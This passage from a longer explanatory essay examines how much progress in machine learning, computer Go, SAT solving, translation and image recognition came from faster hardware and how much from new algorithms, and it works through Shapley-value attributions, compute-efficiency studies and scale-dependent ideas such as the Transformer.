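The factor of 17,000 depends heavily on the choice of SVM-Light for comparison. When Bottou used a slightly different penalty, TRON took 30 to 44 seconds and the stochastic method took 2.3 seconds. On a task that divides sentences into phrases, the standard program took 72 minutes and the stochastic one took a couple of minutes. Many researchers would have used SVM-Light in 2004, so the large factor is a fair measure of progress since then, but it isn't typical of machine learning as a whole. It also applies only to linear SVMs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that with a curved boundary, each step may require comparisons with very many earlier examples.

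The idea was also old. Bottou lists rules that learn from one example at a time for two learning machines, the perceptron of 1957 and Adaline of 1960, and Cireşan's group trained its digit networks in the same way. However, the details of the method mattered. Norma, a stochastic method for SVMs from 2002, had not converged on the physics abstracts after a million steps, while Pegasos converged quickly. The two methods differ in how fast the step size shrinks and in whether the program scales the weights back when they grow too large. A researcher who tried Norma in 2004 could easily have concluded that stochastic methods did not work for SVMs.

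The new programs made training so much faster that this classifier had almost no need for faster hardware, but neither new ideas nor hardware reduced its error, which stayed at 6%. The time saved was still useful to anyone with more examples to train on. Bottou opens his paper by observing that datasets had grown faster than processor speeds over the previous decade, which made a method that needed less computing per example especially attractive.

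### Random games of Go

Computer Go relied more on search than on learning from examples, but it was one of the few areas where researchers measured how much extra computing power strengthened a program. A chess program looks several moves ahead and applies a formula that estimates who is winning. This method worked badly in Go. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, and the best formulas for evaluating a position were no better than a beginner.

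The alternative was to play random games from the current position to the end and count the wins. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that the field treated this as a curiosity and that little happened for ten years. Researchers returned to random games in 2003, and the breakthrough came in 2006 when they combined them with a search tree. Monte Carlo tree search, as they called the method, repeats four phases until time runs out:

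1. **Descent.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring moves through the tree it has built so far.
2. **Roll-out.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it plays semi-random moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. **Update.** It adds the result to the win and visit counts of every position it passed through in the tree.
4. **Growth.** It adds the first new position from the roll-out to the tree.

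A common version, UCT, scores a move a in position s by

W(s,a)/N(s,a) + C·√(log N(s) / N(s,a))

where N(s,a) counts the simulations that tried the move, W(s,a) counts those that ended in a win, N(s) is the total for the position and C is a constant. The second term favours moves that the program has seldom tried. Suppose C is 1 and move A has won 60 of 80 simulations, while move B has won 10 of 20. Their scores are 0.99 and 0.98. The program tries A again, but if A keeps winning at the same rate, B will overtake it after a few more simulations. Most of the effort goes to promising moves without abandoning the others for good.

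Amateur Go players are ranked in kyu grades, which count down as players improve, and then in dan grades, which count up. Each grade is worth about one handicap stone. In the five years or so after 2006, the best programs rose from weak kyu level to professional dan level on the small 9 × 9 board and strong amateur dan level on the full 19 × 19 board. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) reports that two extensions of basic Monte-Carlo tree search made the program MoGo the first to reach dan level on the 9 × 9 board.

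### What faster computers added in Go

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites two studies in which Go programs simulated more and more random games per move. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo rating points, enough for a program to beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time. The gain shrank with every further doubling.

One of the studies, from 2008, also allows a rough comparison between better methods and faster hardware. MoGo played about as well with 64 random games per move as a weaker program, FatMan, did with 1,024. If a random game took both programs about the same time, MoGo's advantage was equivalent to running FatMan on a processor 16 times as fast, or four doublings in speed. By the earlier estimate, a four-core CPU of 2012 was about 18 times as fast as a single core of 2004, which is also about four doublings.

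Those four doublings, at 100 points each, add about 400 Elo points. Grace finds that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that hardware could account for around half of that improvement. If a stone is worth about 100 points, the doublings would account for four of the eight stones gained in eight years, which is consistent with Grace's estimate.

If Go programs improved by a steady stone a year, that is hard to reconcile with a breakthrough in 2006. The early ratings are unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments before they joined online servers, so the ratings might not show a flat period before 2006. But progress can depend on new ideas and still be fairly regular. If the trend really was steady, a forecaster in 2004 could have predicted the strength of the programs of 2012 without knowing that anyone would invent Monte Carlo tree search.

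*A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) predicted that pure Monte Carlo tree search would not reach professional strength on large boards in the foreseeable future, because each gain in strength required too much extra computing. It proposed adding more knowledge of Go.

### Translation and film ratings

Machine translation gained more from scale. A translation program needs a language model, which estimates how natural a sentence is by counting how often its word sequences appear in a large collection of text. Many good sequences never appear, and a count of zero would rule them out, so the program needs a smoothing rule that gives unseen sequences a reasonable score.

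*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants and colleagues at Google, 2007) used a deliberately crude rule called "stupid backoff" to score word sequences. If a sequence is missing from the training text, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty. Unlike probabilities, the scores don't add up to 1. The best refined rule, Kneser–Ney smoothing, was more accurate on smaller collections, but the crude rule approached its quality as the amount of text grew, and required much less computation on very large collections.

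This is the strongest case for scale outside neural networks, though choosing the crude rule was also an idea. Like stochastic gradient descent, the rule does a rougher job than its rivals but compensates by processing more data. The returns still diminished. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, described translation research as extracting every possible pattern from huge collections of paired texts and then tuning heavily. He recalled a group that scored about 0.37 on the standard quality measure, compared with a competitor's 0.35, a gain that a colleague in the field considered really hard to achieve.

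In the Netflix Prize, by contrast, the data stayed the same. From 2006 to 2009, teams competed to predict from past ratings how the film-rental company's customers would rate films, and the winners' error was about 10% lower than that of Netflix's own system. Much of the gain came from new models. An important one, matrix factorisation, describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The rest came largely from blending the predictions of many models.

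More data can't explain the 10% improvement that won the Netflix Prize, but faster computers may have contributed. The contest did not restrict the machines that teams used, and blending many models takes more computing than training one. The gain is also much smaller than AlexNet's, though the two were measured differently, and nobody can predict ratings perfectly because people rate films inconsistently.

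### Grace's six domains

Grace made the broadest attempt to compare the two causes. She surveyed the six fields below for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to learn how quickly AI software might improve in the future. Where researchers had tested successive programs on the same computer, she could attribute the gain to algorithms. Otherwise she subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total progress.

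| Domain | Progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Logical satisfiability (SAT) | 5–15% a year | None, since the hardware was fixed |
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | About half, with noisy estimates |
| Go | One stone a year | Around half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Varied | Roughly half |
| Optimisation with whole-number variables | Speed doubled each year | None, since the hardware was fixed |
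| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in accuracy | No estimate |

(Chess and Go together count as one domain.) She concluded that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, but some results fell well outside that range. A CPU core sped up by 21% a year after 2004. SAT programs improved at between a quarter and three-quarters of that rate, and the optimisation programs improved at several times that rate. Averages over decades can also mislead about a particular period. For one class of linear optimisation problems, she cites a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms before 2004, alongside a 1,600-fold gain from hardware, and then little further gain from algorithms until 2011.

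Grace points out that fast-moving fields attract more attention. The physics figures come from a report that was probably meant to win support for such simulations. SAT programs improved much faster on problems that people chose afterwards than in competitions.

Separating the effect of faster hardware from that of better software is difficult even with good records. A Swedish rating list for chess programs jumped at the end of 2008, when its organisers moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one. At about the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other lists, whose hardware had not changed then, also jumped, but by about 120 points less. The average program on the Swedish list improved by the same 120 points, so both the faster computer and the new program seem to have produced large gains. Without the other lists, one could have credited the whole jump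 to either.

Her evidence on machine learning can't show how much of the progress came from faster processors and how much from new ideas, because it consists mostly of accuracy scores, with no record of the hardware used and only occasional figures on the amount of data. The best reported accuracy for parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of sentences, rose from 92.0% in 2005 to 93.2% in 2008, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Face recognition improved, but the US Department of Defense also doubled its yearly spending on biometrics between 2007 and 2011, so some of the progress may have come from more people working on the problem.

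The closest thing to a causal account is an email from LeCun about AlexNet. He calls the method "my good old convolutional net trained with backprop (and a few tricks)" and attributes its success to a very efficient GPU program that made it possible to train on a large dataset and spend eight months trying improvements. Grace calls her survey preliminary and suggests running historical algorithms on modern hardware to separate the effects of faster processors and new ideas.

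### Which tasks leaned on ideas

New ideas helped most where the calculation was already agreed and only speed mattered, as in training a linear SVM or solving an optimisation problem. A better algorithm can skip unnecessary work, which saves a lot of time on large datasets. New ideas also mattered in the Netflix Prize, where nobody could collect more ratings. Scale helped most in translation, where a program has to handle a huge number of rare word sequences and no rule fully replaces examples of them. Go needed both, because extra computing power made programs steadily stronger only once they had a method that could use it.

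Image recognition is more like translation than SVM training because photographs vary so much. But some methods needed more than faster training and more examples. Oxford's 2012 SVMs learned from the same photographs as AlexNet and still had a top-5 error of about 27%.

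## Whether the gain can be divided between hardware and ideas

How much of AlexNet's success we credit to hardware depends on the order in which we imagine the hardware and ideas arriving, because each made the other more useful. A graphics card helps more when a method can use it, and dropout helps more in a network large enough to overfit. Giving each cause a percentage makes sense if it adds a fixed amount whatever else is present.

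### Why the shares depend on the order

Suppose someone ran both the old and new methods on both old and new machines, using the competition's photographs, and got the top-5 error rates below. The numbers are invented.

| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 26% | 22% |
| New methods | 25% | 15% |

Together, the new methods and the new hardware cut the error by 11 points, from 26% to 15%. If we add the hardware first, the error falls to 22%, so hardware accounts for 4 points and ideas for the other 7. If we add the ideas first, the error falls only to 25%, so ideas account for 1 point and hardware for the other 10. Hardware's share of the gain is therefore either 36% or 91%, depending on which we add first.

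The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

- hardware: ½(26 − 22) + ½(25 − 15) = 7 points
- ideas: ½(26 − 25) + ½(22 − 15) = 4 points

Another way to get the same answer is to start with the gain from each cause alone, which is 4 points for hardware and 1 for ideas. The remaining 6 points appear only when both are present, and the rule gives half of them to each. That seems fair, but no experiment could show that hardware produced 3 of the 6 points, since removing either cause loses all of them.

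The shares also depend on how many causes we list. Suppose the 6 joint points also required a large dataset. If we count the dataset as a third cause, each cause gets 2 of those points, and hardware's total falls from 7 to 6. Listing dropout and the ReLU as separate ideas would shrink hardware's share in the same way, if the joint gain required both.

The pattern reverses when the causes can replace each other. In the handwritten-digit results of Simard's and Cireşan's groups, a plain network on the computers of 2003 had an error of 0.70%. Convolution alone reduced this to 0.40%, a graphics card alone to 0.35%, and the two together to 0.35%. The cause counted first therefore gets nearly all the credit, whereas in the invented example the one counted second gets most of it. The Shapley value gives hardware 0.20 percentage points and convolution 0.15. These results show that the causes can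 interact in opposite ways on different tasks, but they don't divide the progress of the period, because convolution is older than 2004.

### Old SAT solvers on a new computer

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares old and new SAT solvers on both old and new hardware. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to set true-or-false variables so that a logical formula comes out true. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and on a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems, so each group of three could find at most 600 solutions on each computer.

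| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 158 | 240 |
| Three new solvers | 281 | 573 |

The total gain is 415 solved problems. Hardware accounts for 82 of them (20%) if it comes first and 292 (70%) if it comes last. Its Shapley value, the average of these two figures, is 187 problems, or 45%, which leaves 55% for the algorithms. About half of the gain (210 problems) appears only when a new solver runs on the new computer.

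The split also depends on how we score each group. If a group solves a problem whenever any of its three solvers does, the four totals are 87, 124, 124 and 198, and the Shapley values are equal. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

A similar test for image recognition should use several methods from each period, as the solver comparison did. Grasp, one of the old solvers, solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and 76 on the 2019 one, so a test using only Grasp would have implied that 20 years of hardware progress made almost no difference. Siege, another old solver, went from 37 to 93. Testing only a single tanh network on a modern graphics card could be just as misleading.

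The choice of problems also affects the result. The researchers rejected a set from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost every problem in it in under a second, and the newest competition problems because some were too large for the old computer. They warn that their results might not carry over to other problems. They also left out solvers that run in parallel, since the old hardware had no wide parallelism. For neural networks, the same restriction would exclude graphics cards, which supplied most of the hardware gain between 2004 and 2012.

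### Counting the compute that ideas save

Another approach is to hold the result fixed and measure how much less compute newer methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They trained later networks on the same photographs and noted when each one first matched it. The training compute is proportional to

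passes through the training set × images per pass × operations per image

AlexNet made 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Both used the same number of images, so EfficientNet-b0 needed about 44 times fewer operations, or (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39). Over the seven years between the two networks, Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

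New ideas cut the cost by a factor of 44 and better hardware by a factor of 11. These factors multiply, so a laboratory in 2019 with both the new network and the new hardware could have matched AlexNet at about 1/480 of the original cost. On a logarithmic scale, ideas account for 61% of the saving, whichever factor is applied first.

Dividing the gain between hardware and ideas works only if a new idea saves the same proportion of compute at every level of performance, and Hernandez and Brown's data include a counterexample. VGG-11, a deeper network than AlexNet, took 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy but went on to a higher final accuracy, so whether it counts as an advance depends on the level of accuracy used for the comparison.

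The figure of 44 is also less exact than it looks. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had already reached 78.8%, the saving would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. The calculation covers only each network's final training run, not the trials that led to it.

The method has a more serious limitation for the years before 2012, because it takes AlexNet as its starting point. To measure AlexNet's own gain, we would need to know how much compute the methods of 2004 required to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown believe that AlexNet cut this amount considerably, and they suggest that new capabilities in general may represent efficiency gains of 100-fold or more, but they don't try to measure AlexNet's. The saving from new ideas may not even be finite, because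 if a tanh network without dropout levels off at an error of 20%, no amount of compute will get it to 16%.

### A statistical division

Instead of retraining networks, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to the published results of 124 image-recognition models. It predicts the share of ImageNet pictures for which a model's first guess is right:

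accuracy = σ(C) · σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C = α + 0.159 · (year − 2012) + 0.154 · log(compute)

D = β + 0.019 · (year − 2012) + 0.063 · log(data)

C stands for effective compute and D for effective data. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either limits accuracy. The terms containing the year are meant to capture new ideas. One year adds 0.159 to C. To get the same increase from hardware, a laboratory would have to raise log(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or multiply its compute by about 2.8, which equals a doubling every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the average doubling time was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months.

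They then took pairs of well-known networks and used Shapley values to divide the predicted improvement from one network to the other among the year, the compute and the data. This method averages each factor's contribution over the six possible orders of changing the three.

| Networks compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | No change |
| AlexNet and ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
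| ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The research organisation Epoch AI rounds the overall result to 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. As the table shows, the split varies a lot depending on which two networks are compared. Algorithms mattered more in the early comparisons, and compute and data in the later ones.

"Algorithms" here means any improvement from year to year that more compute or data cannot explain. The formula also assumes that this improvement happened at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had too few models, particularly early ones, to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they say their result shouldn't be taken as evidence that the real pace was constant.

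They also found that estimates like Hernandez and Brown's depend heavily on the target. The compute required to reach 60% accuracy on the first guess halved about every eight months, while the compute required to reach 88% halved about every three weeks. Older networks can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, but they might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one. Because these estimates attribute the difference to ideas, a hard enough target can make hardware look almost irrelevant.

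Extending these trends back to 2004 assumes that they also held over the eight years before AlexNet. At one doubling every 16 months, as in Hernandez and Brown's study, the methods of 2004 would have needed 64 times as much compute as AlexNet for the same result. At one doubling every nine months, they would have needed about 1,600 times as much, with a confidence interval from 14 times to 17 million times.

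None of these figures is evidence about 2004, because both studies begin with AlexNet and the research effort behind the later trend was far larger. Hernandez and Brown cite a rise in private investment in AI start-ups from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think that growing investment was probably important for keeping up the pace. Before 2012, the small group of people working on neural networks had trouble getting their papers accepted. Progress could have been slower for lack of people, or concentrated in a few large steps, and we can't tell which from a trend line that starts in 2012.

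### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Recent work on language models has cast doubt on the assumption that the gains from ideas and compute simply multiply. In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They trained small networks with and without the main innovations of those years and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

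Most of the innovations saved less than half of the compute. Their savings also overlapped, so together they reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 found by multiplying the separate savings. Gundlach and colleagues then included generous estimates from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data, but the total factor for small networks was still less than 100, far short of 22,000.

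They found most of the missing progress in the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the 2017 network design that most language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of performance, and about 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, an early Transformer's advantage is 352-fold. A better way of dividing compute between the size of the network and the amount of text multiplies the gain by 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale. All the other innovations together multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total.

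The largest networks Gundlach and colleagues trained had under 30 million weights, and small errors in the measured slopes become large when extrapolated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the training runs of 2023 are about 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale the older design.

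If they are right, though, the order problem applies again, because switching to a Transformer gains little on a small computer and a great deal on a large one. In the invented example, the new methods were likewise worth 1 point on the old hardware and 7 on the new.

It also becomes easy to mistake growth in compute for a stream of new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers replace algorithm A with algorithm A′ and then keep increasing the compute. The advantage of A′ over A keeps growing, so anyone who still uses A as the reference point will conclude that further improvements B and C must have arrived. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a Transformer that uses mixture of experts. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, while its advantage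 over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

The choice of reference point matters just as much for 2004. AlexNet's efficiency advantage over the hand-designed systems could be arbitrarily large, because their error levelled off at around 26%, but its advantage over a large convolutional network made of old components might be modest.

Some evidence suggests that the ideas behind AlexNet also depended on scale. Replacing tanh with ReLUs made little difference in Karpathy's reconstruction of a 1989 network, but switching from ReLUs back to tanh lowered the accuracy of Mishkin's much larger network by seven percentage points. If that pattern is general, a researcher who tested ReLUs on a small network in 2004 might have seen little benefit and abandoned them. The evidence is mixed, however, because dropout and ReLUs together did reduce the error of Karpathy's small network after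 he had made other improvements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the disagreement in two formulas. The usual model is C = A · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. The simplest formula with this property is C = min(A, T), the smaller of the two. If A and T both start at 1, doubling only one leaves C at 1, while doubling both raises C to 2. The whole gain requires both increases, so an equal split between algorithms and compute would be purely a convention.

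The same paper offers a further explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up at the time and looking for algorithms to suit. With less compute, they might have looked for different ones.

### How uncertain the current rate is

Even for recent years, with far more data than anyone has for 2004, the estimates of algorithmic progress disagree widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They assumed that

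capability = k · log(training compute) + b

where a higher b means better algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share the same training recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data. The annual factor is 4 with k from the LLaMA 2 family and 20 with k from LLaMA 3.1. Statistical error widens the range to between 1, which would mean no progress, and 50. Ho and colleagues assume the gain is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

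Epoch AI's review of such studies found estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their error margins. Its author's best guess is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He also suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress has come from better training data. That would make it hard to divide the credit between hardware and ideas, because carefully selected text is neither. The ImageNet photographs raise the same difficulty.

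### Are ideas just compute in disguise?

Shapley values treat hardware and ideas as separate inputs, as though computers could have stayed at their 2004 speed while researchers still came up with all the ideas of 2012. In an online discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one commenter argues that this is impossible and that "'algorithmic' is just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". On this view, researchers always have more ideas than they can test, and they find the good ones by using compute for trial and error. Ideas that come too early are remembered only for who had them first.

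The history of AlexNet partly supports this. Krizhevsky's year of trial runs would have taken a single Pentium 4 more than two centuries. Whatever he learned from those runs would count as ideas in a statistical division, but he could not have learned it on a computer from 2004.

Another commenter replies that most experiments behind new algorithms are small. Researchers try a change on small models, extrapolate, and usually know how a large run will turn out before they start it. This fits several ideas from before 2012 quite well. Glorot and Bengio's test of their starting weights and the speed test of ReLUs both used small images, and a patient researcher could have run either test in 2004.

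But small experiments can be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea that helps only large networks, on the other hand, will look useless in a small trial, so researchers eventually have to test both kinds of idea at large scale.

The new ideas depended on faster hardware much more than the hardware depended on them. If hardware had stopped improving in 2004, some of the later ideas would never have been developed. But the GTX 580 would still have gone on sale without dropout, because people who played video games were paying for it. Treating the two causes as independent therefore understates hardware's contribution. The ideas were still necessary, because running trials produces a new idea only if somebody thinks of something worth trying.

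### The hardware lottery

Faster hardware may also have affected which ideas succeeded. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. One of her main examples is neural networks, which did badly for decades on CPUs and flourished when graphics cards, built for another purpose, turned out to suit them.

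The SAT experiment contains a small example of this. MapleSat19, which had won a major solver competition in 2019, was the best of the six solvers on the modern computer, where it solved 195 problems. On the 1999 computer it solved only 77, while the other two new solvers, Glucose and CaDiCal, solved 106 and 98. A different program would probably have won the 2019 competition if it had been run on Pentium IIIs. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suspected that MapleSat19 had been tuned closely to modern hardware.

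Methods that researchers choose for one kind of machine will look poor on another. Convolutional networks won the 2012 ImageNet competition on graphics cards, so a cross-period test that runs them on a Pentium 4 exaggerates how much progress depended on new hardware. If CPUs had remained the only option, researchers would have developed other methods to suit them. Those might have been improved SVMs or something nobody has tried, and the test can't include them because they don't exist.

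Karpathy gives even more credit to computing infrastructure in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*. He writes that LeCun would have found AlexNet's design and training procedure extremely recognisable in 1989. He would credit the leap to thousands of engineers who made chips faster, enlarged hard drives, wrote CUDA, and built Google's image search and Mechanical Turk. In his account, AlexNet's three inventors did the "final assembly". His account fits the evidence on convolution and backpropagation but leaves out dropout, which LeCun could not have recognised in 1989. His list also includes software, as well as services that mattered only for the data they supplied, so it is better evidence that computing infrastructure as a whole drove the leap than that faster processors were enough.

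### Many laboratories had graphics cards

Many groups had graphics cards, but very few had results like AlexNet's. Any of the other five teams in the 2012 competition could have bought two GTX 580s, the cards used to train AlexNet. Krizhevsky already had a fast GPU program for convolutional networks in 2009, and each of AlexNet's cards had only 1.7 times the peak speed of the GTX 280, which was on sale by then.

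The failure of other teams with graphics cards to match AlexNet is good evidence that owning the hardware was not enough, but weaker evidence about how much hardware contributed between 2004 and 2012. If every team in 2012 could buy the same cards, the cards can't explain why one team won, but the lack of such cards can still explain why nobody won that way in 2004. Some teams with graphics cards also never tried a large neural network, because they shared the general belief that it wouldn't work, so their results are little evidence of what the hardware could do.

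The trenchcoat argument is also consistent with the three years between Krizhevsky's first program and AlexNet. He and others spent those years running experiments on graphics cards, so on this view the relevant quantity is the total number of trials, not the speed of the latest card. But other groups could have run as many trials and did not end up with the same network. Choosing what to try takes judgement, which more computing power does not supply.

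### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. (This σ is unrelated to the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula.) If σ is large, a laboratory short of compute can make up for it with more or better researchers. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

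*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for today's AI research using two models, with opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and researchers are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is near zero. The data on research compute and wages are thin, so the choice between the two estimates depends mainly on whether progress needs experiments at full scale.

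If small experiments were enough to show what worked before 2012, then doubling the number of people working on neural networks in 2004 might have brought dropout and ReLUs forward by several years, and they were delayed partly because neural networks were out of fashion. If only full-scale experiments could show what worked, the extra researchers would mostly have had to wait for faster computers. The answer may differ between ideas. ReLUs speed up learning even in a small network, whereas dropout is useful in a network large enough to overfit.

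A related number is the return on research effort, r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2ʳ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, which would mean that doubling the research more than doubles the efficiency. In this literature, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and improve themselves ever faster, and it requires r to stay above 1. Epoch AI warns that such estimates credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which would make the estimates too high. The 2026 paper describes the evidence on compute as mixed.

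### Forecasts that multiply two trends

Many forecasts treat hardware and ideas as separate trends and multiply them. Hernandez and Brown did this in a part of their paper they call more speculative than the rest. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and algorithmic efficiency grew about 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

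Multiplying the trends in compute and efficiency can give good predictions while both continue, even if one drives the other. The predictions go wrong when one trend changes. If efficiency gains come mainly from applying a few scale-dependent ideas to larger and larger training runs, slower growth in compute will also slow efficiency gains, and the forecast will overestimate both. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion about possible limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation.

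The discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* includes a practical dispute of this kind about proposals to ban training runs above a certain size. One commenter expects that a ban would at most roughly double the time needed to reach a given level of capability, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms through small experiments. The critic who made the trenchcoat remark replies that comparisons across years can be useful for forecasting, but can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

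A forecaster in 2004 would have had trouble extrapolating progress in either hardware or ideas. Growth in single-core speed was about to slow sharply, and graphics cards had not yet become the main source of faster computation for machine learning. Nobody had measured a trend in the efficiency of neural networks. Treating ideas as a separate trend would have meant extrapolating from SVMs and boosting, which suited graphics cards less well than neural networks did.
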